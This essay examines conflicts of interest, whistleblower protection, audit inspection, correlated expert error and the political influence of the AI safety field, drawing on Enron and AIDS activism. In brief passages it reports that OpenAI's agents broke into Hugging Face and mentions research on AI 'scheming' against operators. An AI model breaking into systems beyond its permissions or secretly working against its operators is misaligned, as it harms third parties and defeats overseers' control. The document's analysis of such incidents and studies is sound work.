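Anthropic began trading on November 19, 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. That is about 200 times what the funders on Manifund's list gave to AI safety in 2025, although the founders may spend most of it on other causes. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation, into a charitable fund. Many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires, and the company matches their gifts of stock, but many of them cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

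The listing affects an employee's independence in two opposite ways. Once she is free to sell her shares, she can turn them into savings that the company cannot take away, and if they are worth enough, she can afford to quit. Until she sells, she loses money if she publishes something that lowers the share price.

Donors have a similar conflict of interest. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it. Coefficient says that when it invests in AI companies, it now gives its equity to a malaria charity by default, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grants support.

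These steps remove a personal motive, but the field's budget still depends on how much AI companies are worth. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan's example is Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Manifund, Redwood has a grant of more than $70 million over two years from Coefficient.

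The first question in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cited the AI model Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might not matter much, because safety grants would be less urgent if AI development slowed. That is somewhat reassuring, but the slowdown might be temporary, and a research group that has dismissed its staff takes years to rebuild.

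### Williams's argument and the case for insiders

Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that humanists should lead the opposition to the AI industry instead of effective altruists. His reasons were that effective altruists were too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future.

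The ties are personal as well as financial. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts these ties with her remark to *Wired* that effective altruism was "a bit of an outdated term". According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, was a key figure in the movement's early days but now denies any link to it.

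*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, another forum post, describes a flow of money that nobody planned. Effective altruists took jobs at AI companies, some of them became wealthy, and their donations now reach the organizations that evaluate those companies. The post argues that donors who carefully ask whether a grant is cost-effective may never ask whether their own interests have shaped what they count as cost-effective. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the model-testing group METR, made a similar point in a survey quoted by Transformer, saying "you might think that something was going wrong" if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

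Williams's two complaints need different remedies. Rules about money might correct a conflict of interest, but selling shares would not change the mind of someone who sincerely believes AI should inherit the future.

The best reply to Williams is that insiders have information and leverage that outsiders lack. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character, makes the case for working inside an AI company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He thought the job might be the best way for him to help. Research on corporate fraud supports the claim about information. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied fraud cases at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the stock market regulator 7%.

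Employees can also oppose their bosses in politics. Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI workers had sided with their company's main competitor in their political donations.

However, employees can also use their leverage to protect the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which it had the legal right to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many were loyal to him, and the board had barely explained its decision. But staff were also about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and turmoil at the company might have driven the buyers away.

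Carlsmith accepted equity too, and planned his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares fall. One reader objected that a person who judges whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't. Another participant, who also held Anthropic equity, thought the equity biased him far less than his friendships, his status and the pleasure of having inside knowledge did. If he is right, making employees sell their shares would leave the larger sources of bias in place.

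Insiders' knowledge is a good reason to have some safety researchers at AI companies. But the public can't act on knowledge that stays inside, so Williams's worry about who will oppose the companies remains.

### Protest groups need donors too

Campaigners who never work at an AI company still need an income. PauseAI's budget is so small that one large grant could become most of its income. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include off-switches and speed limits on AI development, which makes him a natural donor for such groups. But the company that runs SFF's grants does not want to support work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse", so an organizer who hopes for a grant has a reason to soften her slogans. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from a single donor, Vitalik Buterin, in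 2021. Humans First relied on a loan from CAIS, which made it easier for opponents to call the group artificial.

Donors could give campaigners more freedom by pooling their money under clear rules. The Astralis Foundation draws on more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. But it mostly funds research, governance and international cooperation rather than street protest.

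The unions and churches that have joined campaigns about AI are the exception, because their members' dues and gifts pay for their staff and no AI donor can close them down. They also have their own priorities, as earlier disputes over coalitions showed, and loss of control over AI is rarely at the top. To be as independent, an AI safety campaign would have to persuade thousands of people to donate regularly.

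### Protecting people who speak up

Leaving an AI company can be expensive. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at Anthropic, resigned and warned the public that AI companies were gambling with human survival. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) repeats a press account that he left two months before his equity vested. Goertzel, an AI researcher hostile to the safety movement, thinks Coxon had long held these fears and that effective altruists helped to publicize them. Both claims may be true, but they don't change how much money Coxon gave up by resigning.

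In 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take away departing employees' vested equity unless they promised not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, expecting to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the story appeared, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from most of these promises.

A ban on non-disparagement agreements would let people like Kokotajlo voice their opinions without giving up their money. It would not let them publish confidential test results, so a former employee could say she was worried but might not be able to show why.

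Whistleblower laws protect employees who disclose some of that evidence. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers employees of companies that train the largest models if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. To count as a catastrophe, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

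Suppose the evaluator whose manager wants approval by Friday calls the attorney general. She has not finished testing, so she may suspect a danger without good evidence of one. She has a stronger case if the company has publicly promised to run those tests, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and protects employees who report violations. A specific promise helps her more than a vague one, so companies have a reason to keep their promises vague. SB 53 does not protect contractors, outside evaluators, or employees who talk to a journalist.

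The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and reports of security weaknesses as well as dangers to the public. Workers could not sign these rights away, and those who won their cases could get their jobs back with double the lost pay. Even double back pay might be small compared with lost shares in a company whose value is rising quickly.

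Dyck and his colleagues also found evidence that protecting whistleblowers may not be enough. Employees did not expose more fraud after a 2002 law protected them from retaliation. They exposed 41% of cases in health care, where a whistleblower can receive a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Such a reward is harder to arrange in AI safety, because preventing a disaster doesn't recover any money to share.

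### Changing who lets evaluators in and who pays them

An AI company can refuse to let an outside evaluator test its next model after she publishes a harsh report. Guaranteed access would prevent this. The European Union's AI Act provides a version of it by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation and appoint independent experts to carry it out. To protect evaluators fully, a right of access would have to cover models that a company uses only internally and let evaluators publish their conclusions without the company's approval, though the company could still ask them to withhold instructions for a weapon.

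Giving inspectors access to a company leaves open the question of who pays them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the inspected company no longer pays. Factories there had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other people recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment doesn't show how much the pool would have achieved without the rechecking.

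Governments could copy this by charging AI companies a fee and having a public body assign the evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute already runs a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research, with money from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as well as charities. Companies have less control over money they give to such a pool than over money they pay a research group directly, but they can still stop contributing, which a compulsory fee would prevent.

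### Auditors before and after Enron

Professional discipline is supposed to protect independence by giving people something to lose if they give in to pressure. Accountants are a good test of this because they already had the licenses, exams, code of ethics and required signature that some people want for AI evaluators. American law required public companies to be audited, but each company's managers usually chose the auditor and agreed on the fee.

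In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that decided Andersen's hardest accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's transactions. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron's work. Bass was a licensed accountant who objected when supporters of licensing would want him to, but Andersen had other licensed accountants who would sign off on the audit.

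Enron went bankrupt that December, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed. The profession's own checks, in which large accounting firms reviewed one another, had given no warning. A month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that Deloitte had reviewed its quality controls and found them adequate.

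The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left companies paying their auditors, but it required independent directors to hire them and barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created an outside body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect the biggest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The board reads the working papers from a selection of audits and can fine auditors or bar them from auditing public companies. Public companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, so a firm that dislikes the board's findings cannot cut its budget.

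Most studies found that audits improved. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) reported that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the reform. Those firms had been worse on average, and the auditors who replaced them were more likely to warn that a client might fail. Some foreign governments would not let the PCAOB's inspectors in, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States by whether the PCAOB could inspect their auditors. Companies whose auditors faced inspection received more warnings about their finances and internal controls, and showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings reports after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the numbers more.

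Lamoreaux's comparison is the most useful for AI safety because both groups of auditors were professionals whose clients paid them, and the main difference was whether an outsider could check their work. More warnings do not prove that each warning was right, but the fall in earnings manipulation also suggests that outside checks improved the audits.

Inspection did not solve every problem with auditing. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024, although it deliberately picks risky ones. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams. The PCAOB is also exposed to politics. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission,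 but the provision failed in the Senate.

An inspector of AI evaluators could work in much the same way, reading the record of every test behind an approval and asking why a manager shortened one. The evaluator could then tell her manager that somebody outside the company would eventually see what she had left out. But accounting inspectors can measure an audit against detailed standards, and AI evaluators have few that everyone accepts. Accounting inspectors can also wait until an audit is finished, since investors can recover at least some of their losses. If an AI evaluator wrongly approves a model that can help people make a biological weapon, an inspection the following year will be too late.

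## Which form of organization corrects its mistakes better?

An inspector can catch an evaluator who skips a test, but not a mistaken belief they both hold. If everyone in AI safety wrongly believed that a certain test would reveal a dangerous model, honest evaluators would run it and honest inspectors would approve their work, but a dangerous model could still pass. To correct such a mistake, a field needs someone who notices it and can make the others listen.

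### Who notices a mistake, and who resists

Professions have formal checks on their members' work. Specialists review a colleague's results before a journal publishes them, and others can repeat the experiment afterward. Recruits learn about their predecessors' errors in training, and a member who keeps making them may lose their license. These checks work well against one person's bad work but less well against an error that most members share, because the reviewers, teachers and disciplinary boards all come from the same membership.

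A profession also has an interest in protecting its control over its field. British public health doctors took 26 years to let people without medical degrees sit their examination. If an association sets a standard too early, members who follow a bad method can justify it by citing the rules. Bioethicists whose job was to apply a few principles had little reason to question those principles.

People in a movement come from many occupations, and some are directly affected by the problem, so they may know things that specialists don't. They also don't risk a promotion by calling an accepted method wrong. But a movement needs a message that thousands of people can repeat, and it depends on the loyalty of people it doesn't pay. A campaigner who publicly doubts the main demand gives opponents something to quote and may lose friends, which is one reason outdated demands are hard to withdraw.

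One kind of evidence that would show which form does better is a forecasting record, in which people write down dated predictions with probabilities and someone scores them later. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a usable example in an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024). Ngo expected AI to publish theoretical physics papers before it could work on its own for a month. Anyone can eventually check that prediction, whereas a warning that AI might someday cause a catastrophe can never be proven false.

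The other measure is how long a group takes to drop a claim after good evidence has refuted it. Nobody seems to have compared professions and movements systematically on either measure, so we have to rely on individual cases.

### A hundred experts who count as five

Agreement among many experts is weaker evidence that they are right if they would all make the same mistakes.

Suppose that *n* experts estimate the chance that a model is hiding a dangerous ability, and we average their answers. Assume that each expert's error has the same variance, or spread, and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, one expert's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate, but if *r* is 1, they all make the same mistake and averaging more opinions doesn't reduce it.

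For values in between, standard statistics gives the answer. If each error has variance *v*, the average of *n* estimates has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has an error variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, that is 100/20.8, or about 5 independent judgments. The table gives the result for other numbers.

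| Experts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.2, hiring another 900 experts adds almost nothing, because a group of any size can never count as more than 1/*r*, or 5, independent experts. Making the experts less alike helps much more. If the original hundred came from two groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group and none between them, they would count as about 9.

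People are more likely to make the same mistakes when they learn from the same teachers, read the same books, use the same data or need the same donor's approval. This happens in both professions and social movements. Most of the early American schools of public health copied Johns Hopkins, so their graduates probably shared its blind spots. Activists who join a movement through the same book and repeat the same slogans will share blind spots too.

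Nobody appears to have measured *r* for AI safety, so the figure 5 is only an illustration. There are reasons to think that *r* is well above zero. One donor supplied most of the grant money that Manifund counted for 2025. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes funders and researchers who work in the same few buildings in the San Francisco Bay Area and London and are often friends or partners. But experts may also agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. The formula concerns only their errors, and an outsider can't easily tell shared error from shared knowledge.

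### AIDS activists learn the science

American AIDS activists corrected mistakes in medical research from outside the profession, and then had to correct mistakes of their own. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) examines how they persuaded medical researchers to listen to them.

In the 1980s researchers tested AIDS drugs in randomized trials, which choose at random which patients receive a drug and compare them with those who do not. To limit other influences on the outcome, they often excluded people who had taken other medicines or whose laboratory results fell outside a certain range. Terry Sutton had an eye infection that can blind people with AIDS, but he could not join a trial of a drug for it because he had already tried a different one. He described his case to the gay press in 1989, shortly before he died.

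Activists knew from other patients that strict trial rules, which were meant to keep the data clean, could make it less reliable. Some people lied to get into trials, and others secretly took extra medicines once they were in. Researchers didn't know how much this had distorted their data.

To make that argument to scientists, the activists had to learn the science. Mark Harrington had studied German art and film and was writing scripts for a film company when he joined the protest group ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to researchers, but Richman later considered him a sophisticated and important contributor.

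Besides their knowledge, the activists had influence because they could say what patients wanted, and researchers needed patients to enroll in trials and follow the rules. They also brought more than 1,000 protesters to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1988 and to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1990. And they found allies among doctors and statisticians who already wanted trials to resemble ordinary treatment more closely.

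The activists could often make both a moral and a scientific argument for the same change. They argued that trials should admit more women, drug users and minorities, because everyone deserved a chance at a new drug and because the results would then apply to more patients. Researchers agreed to broader entry rules and let participants take other medicines. Activists also won voting seats on the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug research.

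They also helped speed up approval. In 1992 the FDA adopted rules for "accelerated approval", which let a company sell a drug based on an early sign that it might work. For AIDS drugs, the sign was usually a rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In return, the company had to promise further studies to prove that patients benefited.

### The activists' second thoughts

That April, Harrington sat on the FDA panel that considered ddC, a drug made by Roche. The data were hard to interpret, and the drug could cause crippling nerve pain. In *TAG at 20 Part II*, Harrington says he voted for approval because people desperately needed new treatments, not because the drug looked effective. Roche never carried out the follow-up studies it had promised.

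In 1993, a British and French trial found that taking the drug AZT before symptoms appeared gave no lasting benefit, and an American trial found that adding ddC did not help people who had already been on AZT. Contrary to earlier hopes, small early rises in CD4 cells turned out not to predict better health reliably.

At a conference in Berlin that June, the researcher who presented the American trial emphasized an unplanned analysis in which one subgroup seemed to do better on both drugs. According to the activist David Barr, he, Harrington and two colleagues shouted that this was false, and she had to admit that the planned analysis showed the opposite. Researchers are supposed to report the analysis they planned, but she did so only after activists objected.

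By then Harrington belonged to the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which had split from ACT UP. TAG described New York's activists as "haunted" by the approval rules they had fought for. In June 1994, TAG and three other organizations asked the FDA not to invite Roche to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first of a promising new class of drugs. Researchers had studied the drug in fewer than a thousand people, for less than a year. Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* reported that TAG wanted a two-to-five-year trial of 18,000 people, half of whom would receive a placebo on top of standard care.

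Many other activists were furious. Roche faxed the letter to scores of their groups, and TAG became, in Harrington's words, "the most unpopular AIDS organization in the country" (*Access Versus Answers*, 1996). At an FDA hearing in September, activists denounced TAG for two days. Harrington later conceded that TAG had rushed ahead without consulting the wider movement.

The FDA gave saquinavir accelerated approval in 1995 anyway, but the companies had improved their studies. Roche doubled one trial to 3,000 people. Abbott tested a similar drug, ritonavir, using a comparison group that TAG's Spencer Cox had proposed. In February 1996 Abbott announced that adding ritonavir to older drugs had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. This evidence was much clearer than the evidence for the earlier drugs when they came on the market.

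Harrington was judging his own side's campaign, and some of what happened doesn't support his conclusion. Saquinavir prolonged life when patients took it with an older drug. More than 50,000 Americans died of AIDS in 1995, and some of them might have lived longer if they had got the new drugs sooner. TAG had asked Roche to supply saquinavir to patients outside the trials, which would have reduced the harm from waiting, but the resulting programs were tiny. TAG also had good reason for caution, since researchers later learned that Roche's dose was far too low.

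The episode allows a rough comparison of how quickly each side dropped a refuted claim. Within six months of the Berlin conference, Harrington had published a report attacking the small, short trials that companies and government researchers were running. Most activists at the September 1994 hearing still opposed TAG. The credentialed experts were no faster. In May 1994 an FDA panel of scientists recommended another drug, d4T, though it could not say who would benefit. When the panel's chair asked whether evidence was required, an FDA official said no.

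A few people who had learned to interpret clinical trials, and whose friends would have to take the drugs, changed their minds fastest. Epstein found that these activist leaders had recreated the gap between experts and laypeople inside their own movement. Some colleagues accused them of being seduced by science, and disputes of this kind helped to split groups in several cities. Epstein saw little or no evidence, however, that researchers had fundamentally co-opted the leaders.

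AI safety campaigners can learn the science as Harrington did, but they will find it harder to get his leverage. Medical researchers could not run a trial without patients, whereas an AI company can test a model without campaigners' cooperation. Drug trials also settled some arguments within months by counting deaths, but AI safety has no such measure.

### What critics find in AI safety

The best-known academic criticism of how AI safety researchers form their beliefs is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024). It argues that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists, people who study threats to human survival, and longtermists (who give great weight to the distant future), have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines the community's web forums and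 career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and argues that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, chooses a career to reduce the risks of AI, and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the same community's forums. If many researchers enter the field this way, their errors will be correlated even if each thinks carefully.

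However, Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community, not to compare it with others. Computer scientists and AI ethicists have their own conferences, friends and favorite books too. We also can't tell whether AI is dangerous from how someone came to believe that it is.

People inside the field have made similar complaints. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the field had made. Nine mentioned too much reliance on abstract theory, eight said the field was too insular, and four said its members did not think independently enough. These are minimum counts, because McLean did not raise every topic with everyone.

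Alex Turner, one of those interviewed, objected to Bostrom's warning in *Superintelligence* that an AI trained with rewards would try to maximize the reward itself instead of doing what people wanted. Turner said this may be true of some systems but is not inherent to the training method. Ajeya Cotra criticized researchers, such as those at MIRI, for keeping their results secret to avoid helping AI developers, because nobody outside could then find the flaws.

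McLean invited people from MIRI, which received much of the criticism, but none was available. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's approach, saying that when it did its most theoretical work, there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Now that there are, he thinks the best work is all empirical. If he is right, the field changed its methods when better evidence became available. Some of the critics agreed that recent research was more empirical.

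It is less clear how well researchers check the new experiments. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie (2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*) found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field.

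That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. One person coded a small sample, with no ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison. Also, a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own results, because other people usually have to read them first. A better test would follow important papers for a few years and count how many anyone tried to replicate.

In a 2025 paper quoted by Transformer, a group of researchers compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its operators, to the ape language studies of 50 years ago. They write that most claims about scheming come from a small set of overlapping authors in "a tight-knit community". Such authors may read too much into a model's behavior because they already expect AI to go rogue. The critics want stricter evidence because they take the risk seriously.

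Researchers with other training might catch errors of this kind. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value research on human subjects less and to collaborate less across disciplines. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and they specialize in research on human subjects, which may incline them to think it neglected.

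"Explainable AI" is a good example of what can go wrong when an assumption isn't tested. Its developers assumed that people would make better decisions if they could see a model's reasons. When researchers tested this, they found that explanations could make people trust the AI too much and decide worse.

AI ethicists, who mostly study present harms such as discrimination, are an obvious source of outside criticism, but the two fields have little contact. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped 6,442 papers from 12 major conferences and found 83.1% "homophily", meaning that most links stayed within one field. As in the example of the two groups of 50 experts, separation could be an advantage because the groups may make different mistakes, but that advantage is lost if neither reads the other's work.

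### The forums were early

Defenders of AI safety's informal culture reply that academic institutions missed the problem for years. People on online forums discussed how to control advanced AI long before most computer science departments did. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. If the first researchers had needed approval from established reviewers, they might never have started.

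Speed is another advantage of the forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science has other problems, including overworked reviewers who hand the job to ChatGPT.

Readers who responded to Transformer added that the criticism was out of date. Training programs now recruit well beyond the old circles, they said, and most MATS fellows publish at mainstream conferences. One doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Surveys of the published literature may also miss much of the checking. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, left out forums such as LessWrong, though it acknowledged that they are central to discussion of AI safety.

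The forums deserve credit for taking up an unpopular idea that many eminent researchers now share, and the academics' long dismissal of it is evidence against relying on credentials alone. But a forum that lets people publish almost anything will be early on some true ideas and many false ones. According to Transformer, LessWrong has also endorsed unsubstantiated claims, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". Before concluding that forums correct mistakes better than journals, we would have to count the bad ideas too and find out how long each lasted.

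Forum commenters can find a faulty calculation within hours, faster than any journal. They are less likely to notice an assumption that most of them and the author learned from the same books. A funder who wanted to test such an assumption could pay a team with different training to try to refute an important result, and promise to publish whatever the team found. Ideally, the team would get most of its income from other sources.

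## Which form has more influence over AI development, and do the two help each other?

So far, experts inside governments and companies have won more rules and decisions than protesters have, and more detailed ones. But most of those gains depended on one president, prime minister or chief executive, and some ended when that person left or lost interest. Public opposition has won less, but in 2025 it helped defeat a ban on state AI laws, even though much of the industry wanted the ban.

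All of this is hard to prove, because we can't see how 2023 would have gone without AI safety researchers. We have to rely on the order of events, what decision-makers said about their reasons, and how well other causes would explain the outcome.

| Outcome | Who pushed for it | What became of it | Evidence that they caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, 2023 | Experts and officials | President Trump rescinded it | Moderate |
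| UK AI Security Institute, 2023 | Experts, with a sympathetic prime minister | Still tests models, mostly by voluntary agreement | Fairly strong |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Legislators, officials and advocacy groups | In force, with some duties postponed | Moderate |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | The company's leaders, perhaps its employees | Due to end in January 2027 | Strong for the leaders, weak for anyone else |
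| Senate vote against a ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Voters, conservative activists, state officials | The ban failed, but the idea came back | Moderate |
| A Congress more open to AI laws, 2026 | Voters and campaign committees | Takes office in January 2027 | Weak |

### Rules that experts helped to write

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. People in AI safety had argued for thresholds of this kind, but after the success of ChatGPT any president would probably have done something about AI. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain had added to Biden's worries. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, but California's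 SB 53 uses the same threshold to define which models it covers.

The British institute is the result most clearly linked to an expert. In April 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI". Two months later the government chose him to lead the taskforce that became the institute. *Transformer* reports that the institute hired leading technical staff from AI companies and that other countries then set up similar bodies. The institute outlasted the government of Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded it, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

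The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Safety advocates, including some who worked inside regulatory bodies, wanted transparency rules and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, but the European Parliament refused, and the Act passed in 2024. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring, so the amendment delayed the first draft's rules more than the ones safety advocates had added.

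Transformer also credits safety researchers with persuading AI companies to spend significant computing power on alignment. A company can easily withdraw that computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but it dissolved the team within a year, and press reports said the team had never received that much. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US learned from climate campaigning that "we shouldn't trust industry". He complains that some people in AI safety still think of certain AI companies as the good guys.

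### Why Anthropic slowed down

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

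The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The estimate is small because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay those milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026),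 in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the company's previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but his proposal would gain less time than that.

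All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's models, so Gould and Bostock's result is not independent confirmation. The two-to-three-day estimate also covers only the pretraining delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment projects. That reassignment may matter more than the delay.

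Amodei made the decision, but it is less clear who influenced him. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic later said that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter on pacing, and that it would explain how it planned to contribute. The order of events fits equally well whether employees pushed their company to act or its leaders already agreed with them.

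The best-documented cause of a slowdown is an accident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said he had felt the breach "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). No campaign or professional standard had made OpenAI pause training before.

A company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again without anyone's permission. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI and co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Companies would probably accept that only if a law applied to their competitors too, and passing a law takes votes.

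### The 99–1 vote and the 2026 elections

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Leicht credits the vote to public opposition, which reached senators through Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

The margin overstates how many senators the public had persuaded. Blackburn had agreed with Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor, to shorten it, and then changed her mind. Once it was clear that the ban would fail, even Cruz voted to remove it. So the opposition probably needed to persuade only a few Republicans.

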